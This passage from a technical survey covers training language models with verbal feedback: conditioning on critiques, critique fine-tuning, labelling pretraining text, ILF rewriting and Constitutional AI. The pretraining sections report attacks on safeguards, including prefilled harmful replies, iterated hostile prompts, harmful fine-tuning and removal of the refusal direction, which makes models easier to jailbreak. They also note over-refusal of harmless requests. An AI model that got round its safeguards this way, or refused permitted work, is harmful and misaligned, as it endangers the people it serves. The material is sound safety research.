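The online stage repeats the process with the model's own responses. Luo and colleagues draw a positive comment from a pool, sample responses with that comment in front, and get new feedback on each one. They then train the model to write each response after the feedback it received, so a criticised response is paired with its criticism rather than the positive comment.

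In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the example, the model's probability of a right answer would rise from 0.20 to 0.69, then 0.95, then 0.99. Repeating the rounds has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, and it also multiplies any error in the reviewer's preferences in the same way.

### Results and what the reviewer knew

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 251,000 mathematics problems. The reviewer, GPT-5-nano, wrote one comment in the style of an ordinary user and another in the style of a professional, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The policy used the professional comments, and GRPO used the scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

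| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage only | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% |

Offline, the policy gained about half as much as filtering did. Most of its improvement, 9.9 of 11.7 points, came from the online stage, where it only matched GRPO. The 0.3-point difference between them means little, because increasing the number of gradient steps per round from one to four raised the policy's own accuracy from 35.3% to 38.7%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the policy again matched the best method trained on scores, with 47.8% against 47.5%.

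Luo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning depends on online interaction and not on numerical rewards. Their results fit that view, but the online stage is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning because, as the paper notes, cross-entropy on a model's own samples is a policy gradient in which every response has an advantage of 1. The online stage differs in that the condition changes with the feedback and no response is trained to be less likely.

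The paper says the method works without verifiers, conversion to scores, or data filtering. The experiment used some of each:

- For the offline stage, the team sampled eight responses per problem, discarded problems where all were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong response from each of the others. This requires knowing which answers are correct.
- The pool of positive comments came from the reviewer's numerical scores.
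- The prompt for GPT-5-nano included the correct final answer, so the comments were far more reliable than most people's would be.

The method does not need any of these in principle, and its loss contains no reward. But the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the reviewer has to judge correctness unaided.

The comments were also less informative than the argument for verbal feedback suggests. GPT-5-nano had instructions to describe the solution with adjectives and adverbs and not to mention where it went wrong. A typical positive comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." The comments covered the same few qualities each time and came from a reviewer that had the answer. They were closer to SteerLM's ratings put into words than to a specific criticism such as "The year is wrong", which probably explains why free text worked here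 and failed in ALT. Training on vaguer comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", gave accuracy 2.5 points lower than training on the professional ones, but still 5.8 points above the model's starting accuracy.

Asking for concise answers caused the clearest failure. Many positive comments praised brevity, so the model wrote shorter responses when conditioned on them. The reviewer called the new responses concise, training reinforced the link, and the responses became even shorter, while the loss became unstable. The team had to remove comments about length from the pool, after which responses grew steadily longer. This is the compounding described above, acting on a quality that nobody wanted to maximise. Other qualities could presumably compound in the same way and be harder to notice than length.

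### Learning to give bad answers

A model trained this way also learns to produce bad responses. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the feedback-conditional policy scored 68.5% when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on blame, compared with 63.8% before training. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, given the same comments in its prompt, scored between 76% and 78% regardless of which comment it received. SteerLM's toxicity on hostile prompts rose from 0.063 to 0.104 as the requested toxicity increased from 0 to 9.

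The evidence suggests that training on poor responses with their feedback does little harm when the model is asked for good ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which never trained on a wrong answer, scored 69.2% on MATH500, less than a point above the feedback-trained policy when that policy was conditioned on praise. In Quark, training on the top band alone lowered the rate of toxic output from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became much less fluent and far more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small top band. Including the lower bands made the output somewhat more toxic but preserved variety that filtering tends to remove.

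Misuse is harder to rule out. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the tokens for the worst bands before releasing a model, which is possible in Quark because those tokens have no other purpose. ALT and the feedback-conditional policy use ordinary words, and a developer can't delete "toxic" from a model's vocabulary. Dong, Wang and colleagues propose letting users control only some of the ratings unless they show a legitimate need, such as writing villains for games. This can work for a model that people reach through a company's interface, but not for one they can download, such as the 13-billion-parameter SteerLM. Lu and colleagues also argue that the added risk is small because a malicious developer could fine-tune a model for toxicity anyway. That is reasonable for developers with training data and hardware, but less so for ordinary users, who would only have to change a digit in a rating.

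### Predicting the critique

The other way to use a response and its critique is to reverse their order, so that the model reads the response and learns to write the critique:

L = −log π_θ(c | x, y)

This is forward prediction, the method from Weston's question-answering experiments. It worked there because of how the network combined its candidate answers. The network added up their vectors aᵢ in proportion to their probabilities pᵢ, with the marker m on the answer the learner had given:

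o = Σ pᵢ ( aᵢ + m · [answer i was given] )

The network had to predict the teacher's reply from o. Suppose John is in the bathroom and the learner has answered "hallway". If the network gives "bathroom" a probability of 0.9, at most a tenth of the marker reaches o, and a weak marker comes to indicate that the teacher will say no. If the network favours "hallway", the marker in o is strong, as it is for right answers in other examples. Predicting replies well therefore required putting probability on the right answers.

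A modern language model has no such bottleneck. It can learn to criticise answers without changing the part of its computation that writes them, so learning to criticise can improve its answers only through the weights that the two tasks share. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, found that the improvement can be large. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with poor-quality answers from the web, and had GPT-4o write a detailed critique of each answer. They trained the model only on the critiques, and at test time it answered questions without writing critiques.

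The table compares this method with the best of three kinds of SFT, which train on the original answers, on answers GPT-4o approved, or on GPT-4o's own answers. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Best SFT | Critique fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

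A strong teacher does not fully explain the advantage, because SFT on GPT-4o's own answers used the same teacher. Longer training texts do not fully explain it either, since critiques cut to about the length of the SFT answers still gave 55.2% accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as critic, accuracy was 52.0%. The advantage may partly come from SFT harming these models. Training on the original web answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 37.4% to 20.2%, whereas a model that learns to write critiques never has to imitate a bad solution.

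Wang and colleagues also compared their model with SimpleRL, an open reinforcement learning project built on the same base model. Their model averaged 50.2% on five benchmarks after 8 GPU-hours of critique fine-tuning, while SimpleRL averaged 50.9% after 1,152 GPU-hours of training. The 8 hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques, but the saving is still large.

The critiques had to be detailed, but they could contain some errors. Wang and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found errors in about 20%. When Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's brief comments for critique fine-tuning, average accuracy fell to 9.1%, about a third of the base model's. Wenhu Chen is an author of both papers, so the result is unlikely to reflect a careless version of the method. Comments such as "correct and clear, though slightly verbose" contain no mathematics, so a model trained to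 write them gets no practice at it.

The two orders therefore seem to suit different feedback. Conditioning works with short, consistent judgements, because the developer must be able to ask for the same judgement when using the model. It failed in ALT when the comments were long and erratic. Predicting critiques works when they contain reasoning that the model can learn from. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because no single experiment varies both the order and the level of detail, and the results come from different models and tasks.

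Training on a better critic's critiques also helps a model correct its own answers. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), two versions of a model got 23.3% of AIME 2024 problems right at the first attempt. After one round of criticising and correcting its own work, the version trained on its own critiques reached 33.3%, and the version trained on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 reached 40.0%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. But when Wang and colleagues had their models criticise their own answers at test time, the models missed real errors, flagged correct solutions, and did worse than when they simply answered.

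Results also differ on whether combining critique prediction with other training helps. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that adding it to imitation of correct answers helped. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in 50,000 worked solutions lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 54.8%, and they suggest that the two objectives conflict. A simpler explanation is that the solutions were weaker training data, since training on them alone gave only 49.7%.

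Critique prediction may be most useful when combined with reinforcement learning. GRPO gets no signal from a problem on which every sampled answer fails, because no answer is better than the group's average. The model can still learn from such a problem by predicting a critique of each failed answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) therefore added the critique loss to reinforcement learning as a second objective. The combination outperformed GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, and the trained model could improve its answers at test time by writing its own critiques.

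## Labelling good and bad text during pretraining

The methods described so far start from a model that has already learned to imitate its pretraining text, including the insults, private addresses and bad code in it. A developer can instead add feedback to the pretraining text itself. People can't annotate billions of sentences, so a classifier does the work:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is program code.
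2. Score each sentence or line with the classifier.
3. Insert a "good" token before each one that scores above a threshold, and a "bad" token before the rest.
4. Train on the labelled text with the ordinary loss.
5. When generating text, start from the "good" token.

If xⁱ is a sentence and cⁱ its label, the loss for a document is

L = −log π_θ(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

This method applies the conditioning described in the previous section from the start of training. Because the loss also covers the labels, the model could generate a "bad" token halfway through an answer and continue with bad text. Developers prevent this by setting that token's probability to zero during generation.

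Without labels, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text comes next. *Steerable by Design* expresses this as a mixture over kinds of text f:

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) p(f | context)

After a few rude sentences, the text as a whole is likely to be rude, so the model tends to continue rudely. When a label marks the text as rude or polite, the model relies less on the preceding sentences to infer this.

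### Five ways to use the scores

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The three tasks, each with an automatic scorer, were avoiding toxic (rude or disrespectful) text, avoiding personal data such as e-mail addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. They compared plain maximum likelihood with five objectives that use the scores.

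| Objective | Effect on unwanted text | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" and "bad" labels | Best on two tasks, second to filtering on code style | Small |
| Filtering out low-scoring documents | Best or second-best | Largest loss on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood, which lowers the probability of words in bad sentences | Large for toxicity, small for the other tasks | Large loss on the toxicity task |
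| Weighting sentences by exponentiated reward | Slight | Clear loss |
| The same, after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward | Slight | Clear loss |

With labels, the average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and was still falling when training ended. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so it would have missed the same kinds of toxic text in both.

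The labelled models were slightly better than plainly trained models at predicting the last word of a passage, and roughly matched them on language-understanding tasks. They were worse at writing programs that pass tests. Filtering was the only method that matched plain training on this task, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents, and leaving a random 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved general ability.

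### Labelling versus deleting

Deleting bad text also deletes anything else a model could learn from it. A document with one insult may still contain useful facts and good grammar. This probably explains why the models Korbak and colleagues trained on filtered data were so much less capable.

A model pretrained only on safe text may handle harmful requests worse than one pretrained on unfiltered text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using a classifier that rated text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Each model then went through instruction tuning with safety examples, followed by a short round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the one pretrained only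 on the safest text. They argue that the second model did worse because it had never been trained on harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it.

The same team also tried changing the form of harmful text while keeping its information. Rewriting it with explanations of the risks lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Labels then lowered it to about 8%. More than half of the improvement came from new text, though the shares might have differed if the team had added the labels first.

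Maini and colleagues used a warning tag instead of "good" and "bad" tokens. They inserted it at random in harmful text, at about 5% of positions, and never in other text. The model therefore learned to predict the tag when it was writing something harmful. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations and at each step drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

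*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) used the same data and again found that, before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Neither study shows how labelling alone compares with deleting, because the safer models were also trained on the rewritten text and the refusals.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, set in an invented world of drugs and effects. There, describing what a drug does is harmless, but telling someone which drug causes a harmful effect is not. The researchers deleted all the harmful text and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model could still work out harmful answers by reversing statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", since it had practised reversing harmless ones. It gave the harmful answer to 30.6%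 of requests when an attacker wrote the start of its reply, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

Deleting every mention of harmful effects reduced both figures to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Keeping those mentions and adding safety labels reduced the figures to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions. The best result combined labels with some deletion, but it came from a world with an exact definition of harm, which real text lacks.

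### Hostile prompts and wrong labels

Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, they gave it the most successful prompts as examples to work from. On toxicity and personal data, the labelled models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of plainly trained models. But the scores rose with each round and had not levelled off by the last. On personal data, the most effective prompt against the labelled model was a list of invented e-mail addresses, which produced a score of 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the plain model.

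Labelling errors may be part of the reason. Suppose that half of bad sentences and 1% of good ones contain an insult, and that the classifier labels one bad sentence in ten as good. The table gives the chance that the next sentence contains an insult in contexts where bad sentences are rare and in contexts where they are common.

| Share of bad sentences after such a context | No labels | "Good", with perfect labels | "Good", with one bad sentence in ten mislabelled |
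|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 45.1% | 1.0% | 24.2% |

In the second context, nearly half of the sentences labelled "good" are bad ones the classifier missed. A hostile prompt can therefore undo much of the label's effect even when the classifier is usually right.

Real classifiers can be worse than this. On a set of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that the classifier released with *Safety Pretraining* missed 30% of harmful responses, while the newer Qwen3Guard missed 9%.

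The same classifier also flags a lot of harmless text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most harmful class. Claude agreed with the classifier on 2.7% of them and rated 61% as harmless. Typical mistakes included website registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Claude's ratings are also only one model's judgement, but differences of opinion can't explain a gap this large. Maini and colleagues used the higher of two classifiers' scores for each text, which catches more harmful text but also puts more warning tags in harmless text.

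Such errors could make a model refuse too much. Minder and colleagues found that the finished *Safety Pretraining* model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for their own models of the same size. But when they gave its base model their post-training, the rate fell to 17.3%. The extra refusals therefore came mostly from post-training, not from wrong labels in the pretraining text.

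### A separate channel for labels

*Steerable by Design* replaces the two labels with 844 features of the upcoming text. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can describe in words. For each stretch of roughly 256 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model received a list of some features that were present and some that were absent. A separate encoder processed the list, and the part of the model that writes text could read the encoder's output, but the text could not change that output. During generation, the model predicts the features of the next stretch itself, and an operator can override the prediction.

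After supervised fine-tuning, the team asked for particular concepts in the model's replies and let an attacker add text to the user's request to suppress them. Under this attack, the model kept 92% of its concept score when the operator had derived the features from examples, and 88% when the operator had only described the concept in a sentence. Two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3, kept 26% and 19% respectively when an ordinary prompt asked for the concept.

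The fairer comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, which kept 85% after the team fine-tuned it to follow such requests. Against this attack, fine-tuning provided most of the benefit. The difference was much larger when the attacker could optimise the model's input vectors directly. The model with the separate channel then kept 81%, while two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept between 33% and 42%. An attacker who can write to the model's internal activity can still remove most of the steering.

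Labels this detailed take a lot of compute to produce. The model trained on 500 billion tokens, but only 54 billion were distinct, so the team labelled each text once and used it about nine times. Labelling 500 billion distinct tokens would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. Using only two labels takes much less compute because a small classifier can assign them.

### Early or late

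Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels need to be present from the start by training models without them at first, then adding them for only the last half or last tenth of training. The personal-data score was 0.0018 with labels for the last half, 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth, and 0.0013 with labels throughout. The fully labelled model took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a late-labelled model reached after one. Maini and colleagues found a similar gap. After the mathematics training, their model complied with about 30% of harmful requests when warning tags were used only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text.

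Sam and colleagues introduced their labelled data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting immediately worked best with SafeBeam, but with ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% usually gave safer models. Models that started later also trained on less labelled text, so more of it was not always better, and the differences may be due to quantity rather than timing.

Minder and colleagues had a larger model write short first-person comments on about 10% of documents, judging the text against a list of principles. Each comment followed a token that stands for the assistant, and the model could not use the comments when predicting the rest of the document. It therefore learned to judge text it had just read, as in critique fine-tuning, rather than to write text that fits a label. Two versions of the model were trained on the same comments, one throughout pretraining and the other only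 in the final stage.

The early version of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about AI 19 percentage points less often than the late version. The difference was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. But the late version resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) at least as well at both sizes. The dilemma tests also measured which of two options the model assigned a higher probability, which is weaker evidence than what it does when acting freely.

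### What survives later fine-tuning

Labels added during pretraining may have no effect if later training doesn't use them. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text, with a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after each passage of up to 100 words. An end-of-text token followed each "Unsafe", so the model learned to stop there. The table shows how often the model complied when an attacker wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for it.

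| Verdicts included in | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Minder and colleagues found a similar dependence on post-training. Their early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers expressed the same character as the comments.

Further fine-tuning can undo the protection. Li and colleagues' model complied with no harmful requests after training on mathematics, and with 7% after training on harmful answers. These results required the company hosting the model to mix about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and to start every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these precautions, the model complied with 20.75% and 79.5% of harmful requests, respectively. When the team fine-tuned the *Safety Pretraining* model on harmful answers,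 it complied more than 75% of the time, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. The 8% that Maini and colleagues reported therefore applies only to harmless fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought compliance back to about 2%. The early models still kept their lead in the moral dilemmas. *Steerable by Design* shows that steering survives supervised fine-tuning, but about a quarter of the fine-tuning data was conversations that trained the steering.

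### Calling up the bad text

The model also learns to write the bad text, as it does with conditioning in fine-tuning, and anyone with a copy of the weights can put the "bad" token first to prompt for it. Erasing the token before release, as Lu and colleagues proposed for Quark, would not remove what the model learned from that text.

Labels may even make some attacks easier. Sam and colleagues found that warning tags made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity, which helps SafeBeam. But when Minder and colleagues removed the component of internal activity that drives refusals, all their models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained with the comments lost the most resistance. They suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm is also easier for an attacker to find and reverse.

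Labelling therefore suits text whose problem is mainly its style, such as insults or untidy code, because the model can still learn something useful from the rest of the text. It is a weaker safeguard when the knowledge itself is dangerous, especially in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. Deleting such knowledge from the training data leaves less for an attacker to recover, provided that the model can't infer it from the text that remains.

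## Rewriting responses to meet a critique and training on the rewrites

Labels and filters leave the text itself unchanged. A developer can also use feedback to produce better text and train on that, as Maini and colleagues did when they rewrote harmful documents for pretraining. The best-known method for doing this with a single response and its critique is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It grew out of a small trial by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, and has five steps:

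1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several new versions of the answer.
4. A scorer picks the version that makes the best use of the critique.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the prompt and the chosen version alone.

The last step uses the ordinary SFT loss. In the Titanic example, the critique gives the correct year, and the rewrite, which ends in "1912", becomes the target. The training text contains neither the faulty answer nor the critique, so users don't have to put "Correct" in front of their questions, and the model is never trained to write the wrong year.

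Rewriting also helps when the model is almost never right and rejection sampling therefore fails. A critique that contains the answer could make almost every rewrite right.

### The importance-sampling argument

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, gave the method its theory. They start from an ideal distribution that favours responses y′ with a high reward R:

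p*(y′ | x) ∝ exp( β R(x, y′) )

Here a larger β means a stricter preference for high rewards, the reverse of its role in the RLHF objective. Minimising KL(p* ‖ π_θ) amounts to SFT on samples from p*, but nobody can sample from p* directly. ILF samples from a proposal distribution q instead, by generating an answer y, collecting a critique c and having a rewriter π_ψ produce y′:

q(y′ | x) = Σ π_θ(y | x) p(c | x, y) π_ψ(y′ | x, y, c)

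The sum is over all possible answers and critiques. Each rewrite's log-probability should be weighted by p*(y′ | x) / q(y′ | x) to correct for sampling from the wrong distribution.

It is also impossible to compute q, because of that sum. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is the same for every sampled rewrite, reasoning that good critiques make all the rewrites about equally good. This is the strongest assumption in the argument. Suppose two rewrites have the same reward, but the rewriter produces one of them ten times as often. The correct weights would cancel that difference. With equal weights, the more common rewrite has ten times the influence on training, so the model learns the rewriter's tendencies along with the content of the critique.

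The final step lets β go to infinity, which gives all the weight to the best-scoring rewrite. The assumption then no longer affects which sample is chosen, because any gap in reward outweighs any gap in q. But p* also changes, putting all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Scheurer and colleagues present ILF as a way to learn a diverse range of good outputs, but the derivation no longer supports that claim. The resulting procedure is RAFT's best-of-K rule, applied to rewrites instead of first attempts.

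Song and colleagues tested weighting each rewrite to correct for its having been written with the help of a critique. If the same model writes the answers and the rewrites, the exact weight is its probability of the rewrite without the critique divided by its probability with it. As in importance-weighted SFT, this weight can become tiny over a long response. For example, a ratio of 0.99 at each of 500 tokens gives about 0.007. The exact weights produce an unbiased gradient, but they made training unstable, and dropping them worked better. They also give the least weight to rewrites that the model would be very unlikely to write without the critique, which are the ones it has most to learn from. Song and colleagues treat ILF as a form of rejection sampling, and it did worse than their own method, partly because it learns nothing from rewrites that fail. Another option is self-distillation,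 which skips the rewriting.

### How much the critique contributes to summaries

In the 2022 trial, Scheurer and colleagues wrote 100 critiques of summaries of Reddit posts. An InstructGPT model produced 20 rewrites for each critique, and the team kept the one whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was closest to the critique's. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen rewrites. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

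The 2023 study was larger, and its results were less impressive. Hired annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, each about the most important fault in a summary, and an ideal summary of each post. With 100 of these critiques, ILF did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the first summaries. Choosing rewrites by embedding was no better than choosing at random. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the critiques they had written themselves were easier to use because they often spelled out what the summary should contain. Raters also preferred the new human summaries to the Reddit authors' own 72% of the time, so the human standard was higher than before.

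The team therefore changed the selection step. They asked the instruction-tuned model whether each of five rewrites incorporated the critique, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question. The selected rewrite beat a random one 56% of the time. The longest rewrite beat a random one 65% of the time, so length was probably a large part of what the raters liked.

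The table shows how often raters preferred each system's summaries to the human ones, using all 5,000 examples where training was involved.

| System | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on rewrites (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with the best of 64 samples chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

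ILF's lead over training on human summaries is 2.4 points, about one standard error of the difference. The safer conclusion is that the rewrites were about as good to train on as the human summaries, even though the human summaries were themselves better. GPT-3 already assigned the rewrites a higher probability than the human summaries, which probably made them easier to imitate.

The last row comes from a separate evaluation and depends on a second kind of feedback, since its reward model learned from human comparisons rather than critiques. Choosing the best of 64 samples from the instruction-tuned model also beat ILF alone. The comparisons and the extra sampling are therefore responsible for much of the success in matching human summaries.

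Scheurer and colleagues also had people rate the rewrites themselves, before any training on them.

| Rewrite | Preferred to the original summary | Fixes the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

A rewrite no better than the original would win 50% of the time. Asking for an improvement without giving a critique produced about half of the total gain above 50%. Adding the critique raised the win rate by 4.5 points, and selecting among the rewrites raised it by another 5.2. The critique had more effect on which fault the model fixed than on the win rate, but half of the rewrites still missed the critique's main point. The team did not train a model on rewrites produced without critiques, so it is unknown how much the critiques contributed to ILF's final result.

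### Code, where tests can check the rewrite

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks with unit tests. The 6.1-billion-parameter model, CodeGen-Mono, failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the tasks, so rejection sampling would have left no correct programs to train on for those tasks. For each one, annotators chose a faulty program, explained what was wrong, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 per program on average.

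CodeGen-Mono rarely managed to repair a program using a critique. About 2% of its attempts passed the tests, compared with 0.4% when the critique belonged to a different program. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of the model as a rewriter, using 44 examples that each contained a faulty program, a critique and a human repair. On 128 new tasks, 19% of the rewriter's attempts passed, and it solved 61% of the tasks at least once in 30 attempts. They then trained the final model on only 78 programs, one working program from each solved task.

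The table gives results on 100 test tasks.

| Training data | Right at the first attempt | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Rewriter's repairs, from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |

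Training on MBPP's own solutions may have worked badly because more of them were improbable under CodeGen-Mono. That would fit the finding that GPT-3 learned more easily from rewrites than from human summaries. ILF's lead over human repairs is only three points on 100 tasks.

CodeGen-Mono did no better than before training when InstructGPT wrote the critiques. In a sample of 50 critiques from each source, those by InstructGPT addressed an average of 1.1 bugs, compared with 1.8 for those by humans. InstructGPT also wrongly found nothing to fix in 14% of the programs and wrote irrelevant comments on 8%. But poor critiques may not fully explain the result, because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs. Those repairs often worked even when the critique was wrong, and Chen and colleagues trained only on the ones that passed the tests. CodeGen-Mono may have learned less from another model's programs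 than from repairs by a copy of itself.

The rewriter's repaired programs also passed less often when the critique addressed more bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the rewriter one correction at a time. That might help, though programs with many bugs are also harder to repair for reasons unrelated to the critique.

### Critiques from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human critic. The team, at Anthropic, started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and had it criticise its own replies against 16 written principles. A typical principle asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last reply. The supervised stage works as follows:

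1. The model replies to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. It writes a critique of the reply, following a principle drawn at random.
3. It revises the reply to remove the faults.
4. It repeats the critique and revision with a newly drawn principle, for four revisions in all.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions, without the critiques.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model's critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and its revised reply advises against it for that reason.

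Bai and colleagues used 182,831 such prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and the training data included some 730,000 revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained on two ordinary replies to each of 135,296 harmless prompts. Unlike ILF, which selects among revisions, the method trains on all of them.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human judgements of harm. It was also less helpful than either of them. Bai and colleagues intended this stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning, which used a model's comparisons of pairs of replies and reduced harm much further.

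The critiques made little difference in large models. When asked to revise without first writing a critique, small models produced more harmful revisions, but the largest model did almost as well as before. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Each critique came from the same model and applied a principle the model could have followed without a written critique, so it added little new information.

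### Models that need a critique and can use it

A critique improves a rewrite only if the model can act on it and would not have found the fault without it. Early models often could not act on critiques. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to delete up to three specified words from a sentence. The 6.7-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right result 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model did so 38.5% of the time.

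Much smaller models can now use critiques. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or naming the wrong software library. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a comment explaining the fix. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision dealt with the problem.

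| Revision | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error, no comment | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Inserted error, with comment | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint, not shown | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaint, shown | 89% | 53% |

The larger model needed the comments less because it found most of the faults itself. The figures for real complaints are less reliable because the automatic judge and human annotators often disagreed about whether a revision addressed the complaint. On a smaller set of inserted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% without a comment, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

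These experiments did not include training, but they raise a problem for ILF's selection step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without seeing the comment. They looked at cases where only the revision written with the comment had fixed the flaw. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the one with the fix 55% of the time for inserted errors and 34% for real complaints. It tended to favour changes in style. A developer who selects rewrites with a general-purpose judge may therefore discard the ones that the critique improved. ILF's scorer reads the critique and answers a question about it, which should reduce this risk.

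*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that even large models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, did not fully use the feedback they received. The models' level of confidence, unfamiliar data and complex reasoning did not explain this, and changing the sampling procedure helped only modestly. The paper recommends training models to use feedback, as Chen and colleagues did with their 44 examples.

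### Training a rewriter on human edits

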